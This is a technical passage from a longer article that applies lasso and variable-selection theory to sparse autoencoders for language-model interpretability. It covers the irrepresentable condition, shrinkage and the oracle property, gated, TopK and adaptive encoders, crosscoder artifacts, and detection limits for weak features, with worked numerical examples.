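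Javanmard and Montanari analyse a two-stage method, the Gauss-Lasso, that can repair this failure. It takes the variables the lasso selected, refits them by ordinary least squares, and keeps the k variables with the largest coefficients. Here the refit gives (1, 1, 0), and keeping two features gives the right support. However, k must be known in advance, and the lasso must have selected all the true features.

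The second requirement fails if the third direction is the normalised sum of the other two. Its overlap with each is then 0.71, and the activation is exactly 1.41 times this one direction. A code with one entry of 1.41 has a smaller sum than a code with two entries of 1, so the lasso returns (0, 0, 1.31). The false feature replaces both real ones, and refitting can't recover them. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for French, one for legal language and one for French legal text. If the model represents French legal text by adding the first two directions, the lasso still selects only the third. The error is harder to recognise when the strengths are unequal. If the real features have strengths 3 and 1, the lasso returns about (1.94, 0, 1.36), which omits the weaker feature and understates the stronger one by about a third.

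### Forty active features

The joint overlap is a sum over all the active features, so the overlap allowed for each pair shrinks as k grows. With perpendicular active directions, the average overlap must stay below 1/k. The limit is 0.5 for two active features, 0.25 for the four in an example by Gauraha and Parui, and 0.025 for forty. Random directions in the running example typically overlap by 0.036, which is above the limit for forty, and they meet the condition only because positive and negative overlaps cancel.

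If k perpendicular active directions have equal strengths and an absent direction has the same overlap a with each of them, the absent direction's false activation is λ(ka − 1)/(1 − ka²) when ka exceeds 1. The table shows the result for forty features of strength 1 and λ = 0.1.

| Overlap with each active direction | Joint overlap | Each true feature | False feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 |
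| 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 6.0 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
| 0.158 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.2 |

In the last row, the absent direction is the normalised sum of all forty active ones and replaces them entirely, at an overlap of 1/√k. Javanmard and Montanari prove that their refitting method works for overlaps up to nearly that limit when the variables are random with this correlation pattern.

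The second row shows how this condition differs from restricted isometry. The 41 directions are almost perpendicular and preserve squared lengths to within 19%, yet the lasso selects the wrong support. Restricted isometry limits how far the estimated code can be from the true one, and the false activation is only 0.02. The false feature becomes large only in the lower rows, where the 41 directions are also badly conditioned. A violation of the irrepresentable condition therefore reliably indicates that the support is wrong, but it is a poor guide to how misleading that support is.

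### How many dimensions random directions need

For random directions, a short calculation shows when the condition holds. The joint overlap of an absent direction with k active ones is roughly normal, with mean zero and variance k/(d − k − 1). There are m − k absent directions, and the largest of that many normal values is about √(2 log(m − k)) standard deviations above the mean. This is less than 1 if

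d > 2k log(m − k) + k + 1

Martin Wainwright proved in 2009 that this is the threshold for random Gaussian variables. As the problem grows, the lasso almost always fails with appreciably fewer observations and almost always succeeds with appreciably more. In the running example, the threshold is about 706, just under the 768 dimensions available. At this width, the formula gives a maximum of 43 active features.

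At finite sizes the change is gradual. Under the normal approximation, an absent direction breaks the condition in about one activation in 300 with 32 active features, and about one in 25 with 40. With 64, an average activation has nearly two such directions. Because the support changes on almost every token, an SAE whose dictionary is close to the threshold will select the correct features on most tokens but fail on a steady minority.

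### Correlated features share directions

There is no reason to expect a language model to place its features at random. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when features tend to occur together. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of many Wikipedia passages, then trained a small autoencoder to compress this list into far fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. The words are the features, so the true features and their correlations are known.

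The autoencoder placed words that occur together in aligned directions. "December" has a positive overlap with "Christmas", and when a passage contains both, each improves the other's reconstruction. The effect can be large, as it is for words connected with the Beatles. The autoencoder barely reconstructs "Beatles" when it is the only word present, but explains more than half of the word's variance in real passages. In 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction.

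This economy can produce false positives. If a passage is about the members of the band but never uses the word "Beatles", several active directions all point partly towards the absent "Beatles" direction. These overlaps have the same sign, so they do not cancel as those between random directions do. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, a negative bias on each word, followed by a ReLU, suppresses most of the false positives. The lasso applies the same λ to every feature and has no such protection, although adaptive penalties can provide some.

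Alignment does not always break the condition, because the active directions in a cluster also overlap with each other. Suppose that ten related features are active, each pair with an overlap of 0.3. An absent feature with overlap a to each of them has a joint overlap of

10a/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 10a/3.7

If a is also 0.3, the joint overlap is 0.81 and the lasso correctly leaves out the absent feature. If a is 0.4, the joint overlap is 1.08 and the lasso selects it. The outcome depends on whether the absent direction is closer to the active ones than they are to each other. A direction at the centre of a cluster is always closer, so a general concept surrounded by its specific cases (a parent among its children) is especially likely to be selected when it is absent.

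Negative overlaps can also persist in structured data. In the same autoencoder, the months form a circle, and "Christmas" lies near the winter months. A passage that mentions every month produces almost no net overlap with "Christmas", because the overlaps from months on opposite sides of the circle cancel.

This evidence comes from an autoencoder with one small hidden layer, and how strongly it aligns words depends on its training. The clusters are clear with 200 dimensions, weaker with 800, and clear again at 800 if training also penalises large weights. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this structural overlap, which reflects relations in the data, from incidental overlap between features that almost never occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. A model can tolerate incidental overlap because it can use context to determine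 which of the two is meant. The lasso uses a single activation without context, so incidental overlap with an active feature counts towards the joint overlap just as structural overlap does.

### Overlap among latents that are active together

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much of the overlap in a trained dictionary comes into play. For two latents i and j, they define effective interference as

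I_ij = (d_iᵀd_j) · E[zᵢzⱼ]

which is the cosine similarity of the two directions multiplied by the average product of their activations. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.5 that are never active together have no effective interference. If they are active together on one token in a hundred, and the product of their activations is then 4 on average, the value is 0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02.

Costa and Tolooshams trained several types of SAE on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token. During training, overall overlap in the dictionary rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. The most constrained SAEs had no bias and used the same unit-length directions for the encoder and the decoder. In these SAEs, the pairs of latents that were most often and most strongly active together ended up with nearly perpendicular directions.

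The encoder computes the active entries as z_S = D_Sᵀx. If the reconstruction is the best possible for that support, the residual is perpendicular to every active direction, so D_Sᵀx = D_SᵀD_S z_S. Together, the two equations give z_S = D_SᵀD_S z_S. If the codes on that support vary in all k dimensions, D_SᵀD_S must be the identity matrix, so the active directions must be perpendicular.

Most SAEs in practice have a bias and a separate encoder matrix, and either one removes this pressure. Costa and Tolooshams found that pairs of latents with high joint activity kept positive overlaps in such SAEs. With a separate encoder, the positive and negative interactions between latents together amounted to 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction. The finding that SAEs separate latents that are active together therefore holds mainly for SAEs with neither a bias nor a separate encoder.

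Even in that design, effective interference measures only how active latents overlap with one another, whereas the irrepresentable condition also depends on how they overlap with absent ones. Separating the active latents may make the condition harder to meet. In the cluster of ten, an absent feature could overlap each active feature by up to 0.37 without violating the condition, because the active features overlapped one another by 0.3. If training made the active features perpendicular and left the absent one where it was, the limit would fall to 0.1. Incidental overlap doesn't affect effective interference, because it involves features that are rarely active together, but it can still cause false selections.

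### Is the condition "necessarily violated"?

Chaudhry and colleagues state that the condition is "necessarily violated" in overcomplete dictionaries of language model activations, which have more directions than dimensions. They use this to explain why L1 penalties perform poorly in SAEs, but do not measure the condition. Whether they are right depends on which sets of active features the condition must hold for.

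If the condition must hold for every possible support, the statement is right for practical purposes. In a random dictionary of the running example's size, the 40 directions that overlap most with any given absent direction have an average overlap with it of about 0.097. When those 40 are active together, the joint overlap is about 2.8. But an SAE only needs the condition to hold on the supports that occur in its data, which is possible even with more directions than dimensions. Chaudhry and colleagues provide a counterexample in their own experiments, where they generated data from 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions with 16 active and described feature selection as "trivial". Wainwright's formula gives about 238 as the number of dimensions needed in this case.

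The sizes of the paper's real dictionaries do not determine whether the condition holds either. The dictionary trained on Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions. With 128 active latents, the formula requires about 3,145 dimensions, so random directions would pass. The Pythia-70M dictionary has 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. Random directions would pass comfortably with 16 active latents, which require 283 dimensions, and narrowly fail with 32, which require 565. Any general violation must therefore come from how the directions are arranged.

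The evidence for such an arrangement is coherence, the largest cosine similarity between any two latents. Chaudhry and colleagues found a coherence of 0.99 in a TopK SAE on Pythia-70M with 32 active latents, and 1.00 to three decimals on Llama. Near-duplicates like these can violate the irrepresentable condition. If two latents have a similarity of 0.99 and only one is active, it alone gives the absent one a joint overlap of 0.99, and a slight positive contribution from the other active latents raises that above 1. If those others behave like random directions, this happens on about 40% of the tokens where only one of the pair is active.

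However, the ninetieth percentile of coherence in the same Pythia dictionary was 0.33, so near-duplicates are a minority. Selecting the wrong near-duplicate is also a mild error if both respond to the same concept. Coherence is also generally a poor substitute for the joint overlap. Forty overlaps of 0.03 break the condition, while a dictionary in which every pair overlaps by 0.5 satisfies it, since its joint overlap with 40 active directions is 20/20.5, or 0.976.

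The remaining margin of 0.024 is so thin that small irregularities in the overlaps could eliminate it. Chaudhry and colleagues report that the condition fails and L1 training becomes unstable in their other synthetic experiment, where all the directions share a large common component and the expected overlap is 0.9. A thin margin may explain these results, since exactly equal overlaps would leave only 0.007 with 16 active features. The claim is thus plausible for highly coherent dictionaries, but it is inferred from coherence, which does not guarantee a violation.

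### Removing what the directions share

When variables overlap because they all share a few components, statisticians can remove the overlap before selecting variables. Fan and colleagues developed a method of doing this for economic data, where hundreds of indicators rise and fall together. To illustrate the problem, they simulated 100 observations of 200 equally correlated variables, 10 of which mattered. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.95, the lasso selected false variables earlier and found the exact set less often. With exactly equal correlations, the irrepresentable condition holds at any correlation below 1, but its margin shrinks from 1 to 0.005 over that range, and chance variation in 100 observations easily exceeds 0.005.

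Their remedy, factor adjustment, splits each variable into a part explained by a few common factors and a remainder specific to that variable. The factors are estimated by principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the data vary most. For linear regression, the method then subtracts the part the factors explain from the response and from every variable, and applies the lasso to the remainders. The coefficients keep their meaning because a variable's remainder has the same coefficient as the variable itself. In their simulations, the adjusted method selected the true variables even under strong correlation, and the adjustment did not worsen selection when the correlation was weak.

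To apply this to a dictionary, one would find the few axes that most directions share, project both the activation and the dictionary onto the space perpendicular to them, and find the sparse code there. If every pair of directions overlaps by 0.5 because of a single shared axis, removing that axis reduces the joint overlap from 0.976 to near zero. Subtracting the decoder's offset b does not remove the shared component, because b is the same for every activation, while the shared component grows with the total strength of the active features and so differs between tokens.

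Factor adjustment suits the dominant direction that Hu and colleagues found in real activations, provided the feature directions also share it. It is less suited to the clusters in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, because each cluster has its own shared component, and taking out hundreds of these would remove many of the dimensions that selection depends on. Factor adjustment also cannot separate near-duplicates, since it would leave only the small differences between them.

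### Measuring the condition on a trained dictionary

No one appears to have published a measurement of the irrepresentable condition on a trained SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It uses the Babel function, which is the largest total of absolute overlaps between any one direction and r others. On image models, standard SAEs had lower totals across the whole dictionary than an SAE that builds its code one direction at a time, but the latents that the standard SAEs activated together overlapped more. The whole-dictionary total covers the worst possible group, which may never be active together, and the total for latents active together leaves out the absent ones. Both also ignore the signs of the overlaps, which determine whether the condition holds for nonnegative codes.

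*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives and tests a different condition, which every dictionary that is optimal for the L1 objective with nonnegative codes must satisfy. The condition relates each direction's overlaps to the codes on tokens where its latent is off. Real SAEs satisfied the condition on their training data and increasingly failed it on data further from that training data. The condition tests whether a dictionary could be optimal for its data, not whether the lasso selects the right features with it.

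Unlike restricted isometry, this condition can be checked directly with one calculation per token, which takes about as much compute as running the encoder once. For a token with 40 active latents, one solves the 40 equations D_SᵀD_S w = 1, then takes the inner product of D_S w with every other direction in the dictionary. An inner product above 1 identifies a latent that the lasso would wrongly add if the 40 were the true support.

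The weak point is the assumption that the 40 are the true support. For a language model, the only available supports come from the SAE itself. If the SAE has already replaced two features with their sum, the test starts from the wrong set and may miss the problem. In synthetic data with realistic correlations, such as the word lists of Prieto and colleagues, the true supports are known, so the same calculation would show how often correlated features break the condition.

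## Shrinkage and the oracle property

A code can have exactly the right support but the wrong activation strengths. The L1 penalty causes this error systematically. Statisticians have designed other penalties to avoid it, and several newer SAE designs correct it in similar ways.

### Why every surviving coefficient loses λ

Take a single direction of length one, and let z be its inner product with the activation, which is the least squares estimate of its strength. The lasso chooses the strength θ that minimises

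½(z − θ)² + λ|θ|

As in the previous section, the slopes of the error and the penalty must balance at a nonzero minimum, so z − θ = λ. This gives soft thresholding, where θ is z − λ if z is above λ and zero otherwise. Strong and weak features above the threshold all lose λ because the penalty has the same slope everywhere.

A smaller λ would reduce this bias but let in more false features. Suppose that 40 features are active in the running example and that each of the 4,096 entries has noise with standard deviation σ. Setting λ to 4σ removes nearly all the false features, but it also lowers the estimated strength of every active feature by 4σ. Setting λ to σ reduces the bias to σ but lets in about 640 false features.

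When researchers choose λ by how well the model predicts, they tend to get a small λ and select many irrelevant variables. Fan and Lv give this as a reason for the lasso's false positives. In *A Short Note of Comparison between Convex and Non-convex Penalized Likelihood*, Du (2025) simulated 200 observations of 1,000 variables, ten of which had a true coefficient of 1. The lasso's estimates were most accurate at λ = 0.12, where it selected far more than ten variables. It selected the right number only when λ was above 0.35, where its estimates were poor.

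### The oracle property and the slope of the penalty

In 2001 the statisticians Jianqing Fan and Runze Li proposed the oracle property as a standard for a better method. An estimator has this property if the probability that it sets every truly zero coefficient to zero approaches one as the number of observations n grows. Its estimates of the other coefficients must also become as accurate as those from least squares on the true variables alone. The "oracle" is an imaginary adviser who reveals the true variables in advance.

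The lasso generally lacks the oracle property because estimating coefficients accurately and removing every false variable require different penalties. When the squared error is averaged over n observations, the noise in each coefficient falls like 1/√n. The penalty λ must fall at least that fast for accurate estimation, but more slowly to remove every false variable. Hui Zou showed in 2006 that this conflict exists even when the number of variables is small and fixed.

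Fan and Li's solution was a penalty whose slope depends on the size of the coefficient. A positive slope at zero sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and a slope of zero at large values leaves large coefficients unchanged. Their penalty, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), has slope λ for coefficients up to λ. The slope then falls linearly to zero at aλ, where a is usually 3.7. Cun-Hui Zhang's minimax concave penalty (MCP) has a slope that starts falling immediately and also reaches zero at aλ. As a approaches 1, MCP approaches hard thresholding.

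Zou's adaptive lasso gives each coefficient a penalty with a constant slope, but the slope varies between coefficients. It multiplies λ by the weight 1/|initial estimate|^γ, so a coefficient with a large initial estimate gets a small penalty. The table shows what each method returns for four uncorrelated variables with λ = 1, using least squares as the initial estimate and γ = 1.

| Method | 5 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
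|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| SCAD, a = 3.7 | 5 | 2.59 | 0.2 | 0 |
| MCP, a = 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Adaptive lasso | 4.8 | 2.67 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Hard thresholding | 5 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |

Hard thresholding does not bias the coefficients it keeps, but it is unstable near the threshold. With a threshold of 1, an estimate of 0.99 becomes 0, while 1.01 stays at 1.01. SCAD and MCP avoid this jump.

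A flat penalty can also correct the support. In the previous section's example, the lasso added an absent direction that overlapped two active features by 0.6 each, because this lowered the total penalty. With SCAD and λ = 0.1, the penalty is flat above 0.37, so slightly shrinking the active features' coefficients does not reduce the penalty, and the correct code (1, 1, 0) is a minimum.

This does not help when the absent direction is the normalised sum of the two active ones. The correct code is still a local minimum, but (0, 0, 1.41) also fits exactly and has a lower penalty because it uses one feature instead of two. Theorems about SCAD often guarantee only that a good local minimum exists, and an algorithm may find a different one.

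SCAD and MCP have the oracle property only when λ is large compared with the noise and small compared with the weakest true coefficient, and the active variables are not nearly dependent. Fan and Lv show that, under these conditions, the active variables can overlap with absent ones much more than the irrepresentable condition allows. For the adaptive lasso, the oracle property requires an initial estimate that already separates true variables from false ones. Least squares can provide this when observations far outnumber variables, but not for a sparse code, which has more unknowns than equations. If the initial estimate of a coefficient is zero, the adaptive lasso cannot bring that variable back, because the penalty on it is infinite.

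### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK encoders

Comparing the length of an SAE's reconstruction with that of the original activation can overestimate shrinkage, because a reconstruction that misses part of the activation is shorter even if it has no bias. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the single rescaling factor that minimised the error across all reconstructions. On a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, standard L1 SAEs produced reconstructions that were too small, and the bias grew with λ.

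A gated SAE separates selection from estimation. A gate determines whether each latent is active, and a second calculation sets its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's input. An additional loss trains the gate to be useful for reconstruction, using a frozen copy of the decoder so that this loss does not alter the dictionary.

The gate and the strength use the same encoder direction w, up to a positive scale factor s. With u = w · (x − b), the gate opens when u + g is positive, and the strength is su + h, where g and h are learned offsets. The gate therefore opens exactly when the strength exceeds h − sg. Together, the gate and the strength form a JumpReLU, which returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

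Gated SAEs removed the measured shrinkage and typically needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality. To test how much of this gain came from correcting the strengths, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a standard SAE and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This also removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement, so most of the gain came from learning better directions. In blind ratings, people found the gated SAE's latents about as interpretable as the standard ones, with at most weak evidence of an advantage.

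These encoders correspond to the statistical methods as follows:

- A standard ReLU encoder can carry out soft thresholding, with a negative offset in the role of −λ.
- A JumpReLU encoder carries out hard thresholding with a separate learned threshold for each latent.
- A TopK encoder also carries out hard thresholding, but its threshold changes from token to token so that k latents remain.
- A gated encoder resembles refitting after selection, but with shared directions it is hard thresholding.

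True refitting solves a new least squares problem for the selected directions, as the Gauss-Lasso and orthogonal matching pursuit do. Its estimates can differ from a TopK encoder's when active directions overlap. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and both features have strength 1. Each direction's inner product with the activation is 1.5, so a TopK encoder that uses the dictionary directions as its weights returns 1.5 for both, while refitting returns the correct value of 1. A trained encoder can learn weights that cancel some overlaps, but with more directions than dimensions it cannot cancel them all. Removing the L1 bias therefore does not make the strengths correct, and none of these encoders automatically has the oracle property.

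### How shrinkage made shared features look new

Shrinkage has also produced a false research finding. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each latent has one activation and a separate decoder direction for each model. If the base model's direction is near zero in length, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model. Earlier work had suggested that these "chat-only" latents were concepts introduced by chat training.

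Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new to the chat model. They call one of them complete shrinkage. The penalty multiplies a latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder lengths, so it penalizes the latent's contribution to each model separately. Suppose a concept contributes 5 to the chat model's activations and 0.8 to the base model's, with λ = 1 and the same loss as above. Soft thresholding leaves 4 in the chat model and nothing in the base model, so the concept looks new.

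The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. A shared latent that contributes 3 to each model has a total penalty of 6. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that contribute 3 each also have a total penalty of 6, so the L1 penalty does not favor the shared latent. Limiting the number of active latents would favor it, because it takes one latent instead of two to represent the concept.

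The test for these errors measured how well each supposedly chat-only latent, once rescaled, could explain the base model's activations. If the latent explains part of the base model's reconstruction error, this suggests complete shrinkage. If it explains part of the reconstruction itself, other latents already represent the concept in the base model.

In an L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. In a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch instead of penalising their size, most chat-only latents passed. The number that pass depends on the cut-offs, but BatchTopK gave more genuine chat-specific latents at every cut-off tried.

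Minder and colleagues confirmed the difference with an intervention. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much of the gap to the normal chat model's output each group closed. For BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap early in the response, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, looking chat-specific did not predict a larger effect. All the latents together closed 78% of the gap in both crosscoders, so the L1 crosscoder captured the difference between the models about as well but attributed it to the wrong latents.

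BatchTopK does not fully solve the problem of finding new concepts, because crosscoders cannot show whether chat training created a concept or made an existing one active in different situations.

### The adaptive elastic net SAE

Chaudhry and colleagues bring the adaptive lasso directly into SAE training. Their loss is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ) + λ₂‖z‖²

The weights w reduce the L1 penalty on latents with high average activation. The squared penalty stabilises the code when directions are nearly dependent. It comes from the elastic net, which combines L1 and squared penalties.

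An adaptive lasso would normally need an initial estimate for every token. The method instead keeps a running average of each latent's activation over many tokens. A latent's weight is the ratio of a reference value (the mean of the top 5% of these averages) to the latent's own average, raised to the power γ. With γ = 0.5, a latent whose average is a quarter of the reference gets a weight of 2. The weights stay between 0.01 and 10, and all equal 1 early in training, so that an unlucky start does not permanently disable a latent.

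This differs substantially from Zou's method because the average depends on both how strong a feature is and how often it occurs. Suppose one feature is active on one token in 10,000 with strength 5, and another on one token in ten with strength 1. The rare feature's average is 200 times smaller, so its weight is about 14 times larger before the limits apply. The method can therefore shrink rare, strong features more than common, weak ones. All latents outside the top 5% have weights of at least 1.

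The selection theorem takes the dictionary as fixed and makes three assumptions:

- Every latent that belongs in the dictionary has an average activation above some positive minimum.
- The running averages converge to the averages that the correct set of latents would produce.
- The L1 penalty tends to zero for the latents that belong and to infinity for the others.

Under its assumptions, the method identifies the true latents and removes the L1 shrinkage. It does not require the irrepresentable condition, but those assumptions already provide most of the separation between true and false latents.

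The theorem covers only which latents are ever used, not which are active on a given token. In its limit, the L1 penalty disappears for every latent that belongs, leaving a nonnegative least squares fit with a small squared penalty. The earlier dictionary contains French, legal language and their normalised sum, French legal text. If each is needed on some token, all three belong. When French and legal language are both active at strength 1, the limiting code is about (0.5, 0.5, 0.71). All three latents are active, which is the wrong support for this token, but the theorem's conclusion still holds. In practice, sparsity on each token comes from the L1 penalty on the latents that belong, which the theorem assumes vanishes.

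The experiments compare the method, AEN-SAE, with TopK. On synthetic data with independent directions, all the methods worked reasonably well, and AEN-SAE had no dead latents (latents that never activate over a long stretch of training) but explained slightly less variance. The table shows the harder cases, including synthetic directions with an expected overlap of 0.9.

| Data | Active latents, about | Dead latents: TopK | Dead latents: AEN-SAE | Explained variance: TopK | Explained variance: AEN-SAE |
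|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, high overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Synthetic, high overlap | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

AEN-SAE usually keeps more latents in use than TopK, but the comparison probably overstates this advantage because the TopK models lacked the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead latents. On real models, AEN-SAE reconstructs less accurately than TopK, and much less accurately on Llama. An adaptive lasso without the squared penalty often collapsed when directions overlapped strongly.

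AEN-SAE probably still causes some shrinkage. On Pythia-70M with about 128 active latents, its reconstructions were 0.88 times the length of the original activations, compared with 0.95 for TopK. Part of this gap reflects AEN-SAE's lower explained variance, which was 85%. But an unbiased reconstruction that explained 85% of the variance would be about 0.92 times the original length, which is still higher than 0.88.

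It is also unclear why AEN-SAE uses its latents more evenly. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to heavier penalties on frequently active latents, but their formula penalizes those latents less. The synthetic tests measured reconstruction, sparsity and the use of latents, but did not check whether the right latents were active on each token.

### Coefficients near the detection limit

The oracle property can be misleading even where it holds. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, compare it with a counterexample by Joseph Hodges. Hodges' method estimates a mean from n observations with variance 1 by taking the sample average, but replaces it with zero if its absolute value is below n^(−1/4).

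With 10,000 observations, the threshold is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. If the true mean is 0, the method almost always returns exactly 0, and if it is 1, the threshold makes no difference. But if the true mean is 0.05, the method almost always returns 0, and its mean squared error is 25 times that of the ordinary average. With 100 million observations, the threshold is 0.01, and at a true mean of 0.005 the method's mean squared error is 2,500 times that of the ordinary average.

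For any fixed mean, the problem disappears once n is large enough, which is what it means for the oracle property to hold pointwise. However, the means that cause the problem move closer to zero as n grows, so no sample size avoids it for all means.

Leeb and Pötscher prove that if a method reliably finds zeros, its worst-case squared error, multiplied by the sample size n, grows without bound as n increases. Reliably finding zeros means that when a coefficient is exactly zero, the method returns zero with probability approaching one. Data from a coefficient of s/√n are too similar to data from a zero coefficient for the method to behave very differently, so it also tends to return zero there. The squared error is then s²/n, and s can be as large as we like. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) proves related results for Hodges-type estimators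 under weaker conditions.

In simulations with eight variables, SCAD did well when each coefficient was either very close to zero or large. For coefficients in between, with 60 observations, its worst error was about twice that of least squares, and with 960 it was about three times as large. Stronger penalties improved the results at zero but worsened them for intermediate coefficients.

The usual reply is to assume a minimum signal size, so that no true coefficient lies in the troublesome range. The simulations support this reply, but the assumption is hard to confirm from data because coefficients too small to detect look like zeros.

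For SAEs, the number of observations per token is fixed, so the problem does not grow with more training text, but it still exists at any fixed size. The table gives the mean squared error for one feature when the noise has variance 1 and the threshold is 3.

| True strength | Least squares | Hard thresholding | Soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
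| 8 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |

Hard thresholding corrects the shrinkage in the estimate for a strong feature, but it improves the estimate much less for a feature at the threshold, which it sets to zero half the time.

A minimum signal size is also harder to justify for individual tokens than for a whole dictionary. Chaudhry and colleagues defend their minimum by arguing that variation in the model would mask a feature with a tiny average activation. But a feature can have a high average and still be weak on many tokens. If its strength varies continuously from zero upwards, some of its activations will always fall near the threshold.

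Exact selection may therefore be the wrong goal for faint activations. In *The Sparsity and Bias of the LASSO Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Zhang and Huang (2008) allow many small nonzero coefficients, as long as the sum of their absolute values is small enough. Under a condition similar to restricted isometry, they prove that the lasso still selects every sufficiently large coefficient and that the total number selected stays roughly proportional to the number of large ones. If a similar guarantee held for a sparse code, a zero would be evidence that a feature is not strongly active, though the feature could still be faintly active.

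## Noise, weak features and the choice of sparsity level

A feature can be present in an activation but too weak for any method to find. Variable selection theory gives a rough minimum strength for detection, which depends on the noise and the number of candidate features. What counts as noise is less clear for a language model than for a medical study. This uncertainty also affects the choice of how many latents in an SAE should be active.

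### How strong a feature must be

The irrepresentable condition prevents the lasso from selecting false variables, but as Gauraha and Parui point out, it doesn't ensure that the lasso selects the true ones. For that, the true variables' coefficients must also exceed a minimum size, a requirement called the beta-min condition.

The size follows from how noise affects the absent features. Suppose that every coordinate of an activation has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Each dictionary direction has length one, so its inner product with the noise also has standard deviation σ. Most absent features therefore give readings near zero, but with m directions the largest false reading is around

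σ√(2 log m)

In a dictionary of 4,096 directions, a feature weaker than 4.1σ does not stand out from the absent ones. This limit rises only slowly with dictionary size, reaching 4.9σ for 131,072 directions.

Nelson and colleagues scaled their activations and directions to length one, which makes the limit easy to calculate for their SAEs. Their standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, which has the running example's sizes, left a squared error of 0.166. If this error is noise spread evenly over the 768 coordinates, then

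σ = √(0.166/768) ≈ 0.0147

limit ≈ 4.08 × 0.0147 ≈ 0.060

The 40 active latents share the remaining squared length of 0.834. If their directions are nearly perpendicular, a typical latent has a strength of √(0.834/40) ≈ 0.144, more than twice the limit. The table shows how often a feature's reading would exceed the limit.

| Strength | Share of the activation's squared length | Chance of exceeding the limit |
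|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 0.045 | 0.20% | 15% |
| 0.060 | 0.36% | 50% |
| 0.075 | 0.56% | 85% |
| 0.144 | 2.1% | nearly 100% |

This limit admits an absent feature on about one token in eleven. Lowering it to 3σ, or 0.044, would catch more faint features but admit about five absent ones per token.

These figures are probably optimistic. The decoder's offset b also accounts for part of the activation, and if it supplied half of the squared length, the typical strength would fall to 0.09. The calculation assumes a method that fits all the active features jointly. If an encoder instead took each direction's inner product with the activation, the other active features would interfere. With random directions, noise and interference together have a standard deviation of 1/√768 = 0.036, which raises the limit to 0.147. The encoder would then miss a typical feature about half the time.

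The general theorems require much greater strengths. For variables that may overlap, Gauraha and Parui give a sufficient minimum strength that grows with the number of active variables. With 40 active features and λ = 0.06, their condition requires every strength to be above 19, but the whole activation has length 1. Like the coherence guarantee, this bound is too conservative to be informative here.

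### Structure in the residual

A squared error of 0.166 could come entirely from features missing from the dictionary rather than from noise. For example, 46 missing perpendicular features, each with a strength of 0.06, would leave that much error.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much structure these residuals contain. They analysed 329 SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitting linear regressions on 150,000 activations and testing them on another 97,000. A linear function of the activation generally predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the residual's squared length.

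SAE residuals are systematically larger on some tokens than on others, and these are mostly the same tokens for larger and smaller SAEs. If the residuals were independent noise of constant variance, their squared length in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would vary by only about 3% from token to token, and no linear function of the activation could predict that variation.

Engels and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the residual vector itself from the activation, and explained between 15% and 72% of it. They take this as a sign that SAEs largely fail to learn some subspaces. This evidence is weaker, because the activation includes its own noise, so even pure noise is partly predictable from it. In the Pythia example, the regression would explain about 17% of the residual if signal and noise were both spread evenly across dimensions, and more if the signal occupied only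 a few dimensions.

In the middle layers, the part that the regression could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, when the number of active latents was fixed. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and their latents were slightly less interpretable. Engels and colleagues conclude that the unpredictable part probably contains fewer undiscovered linear features. Both parts still affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

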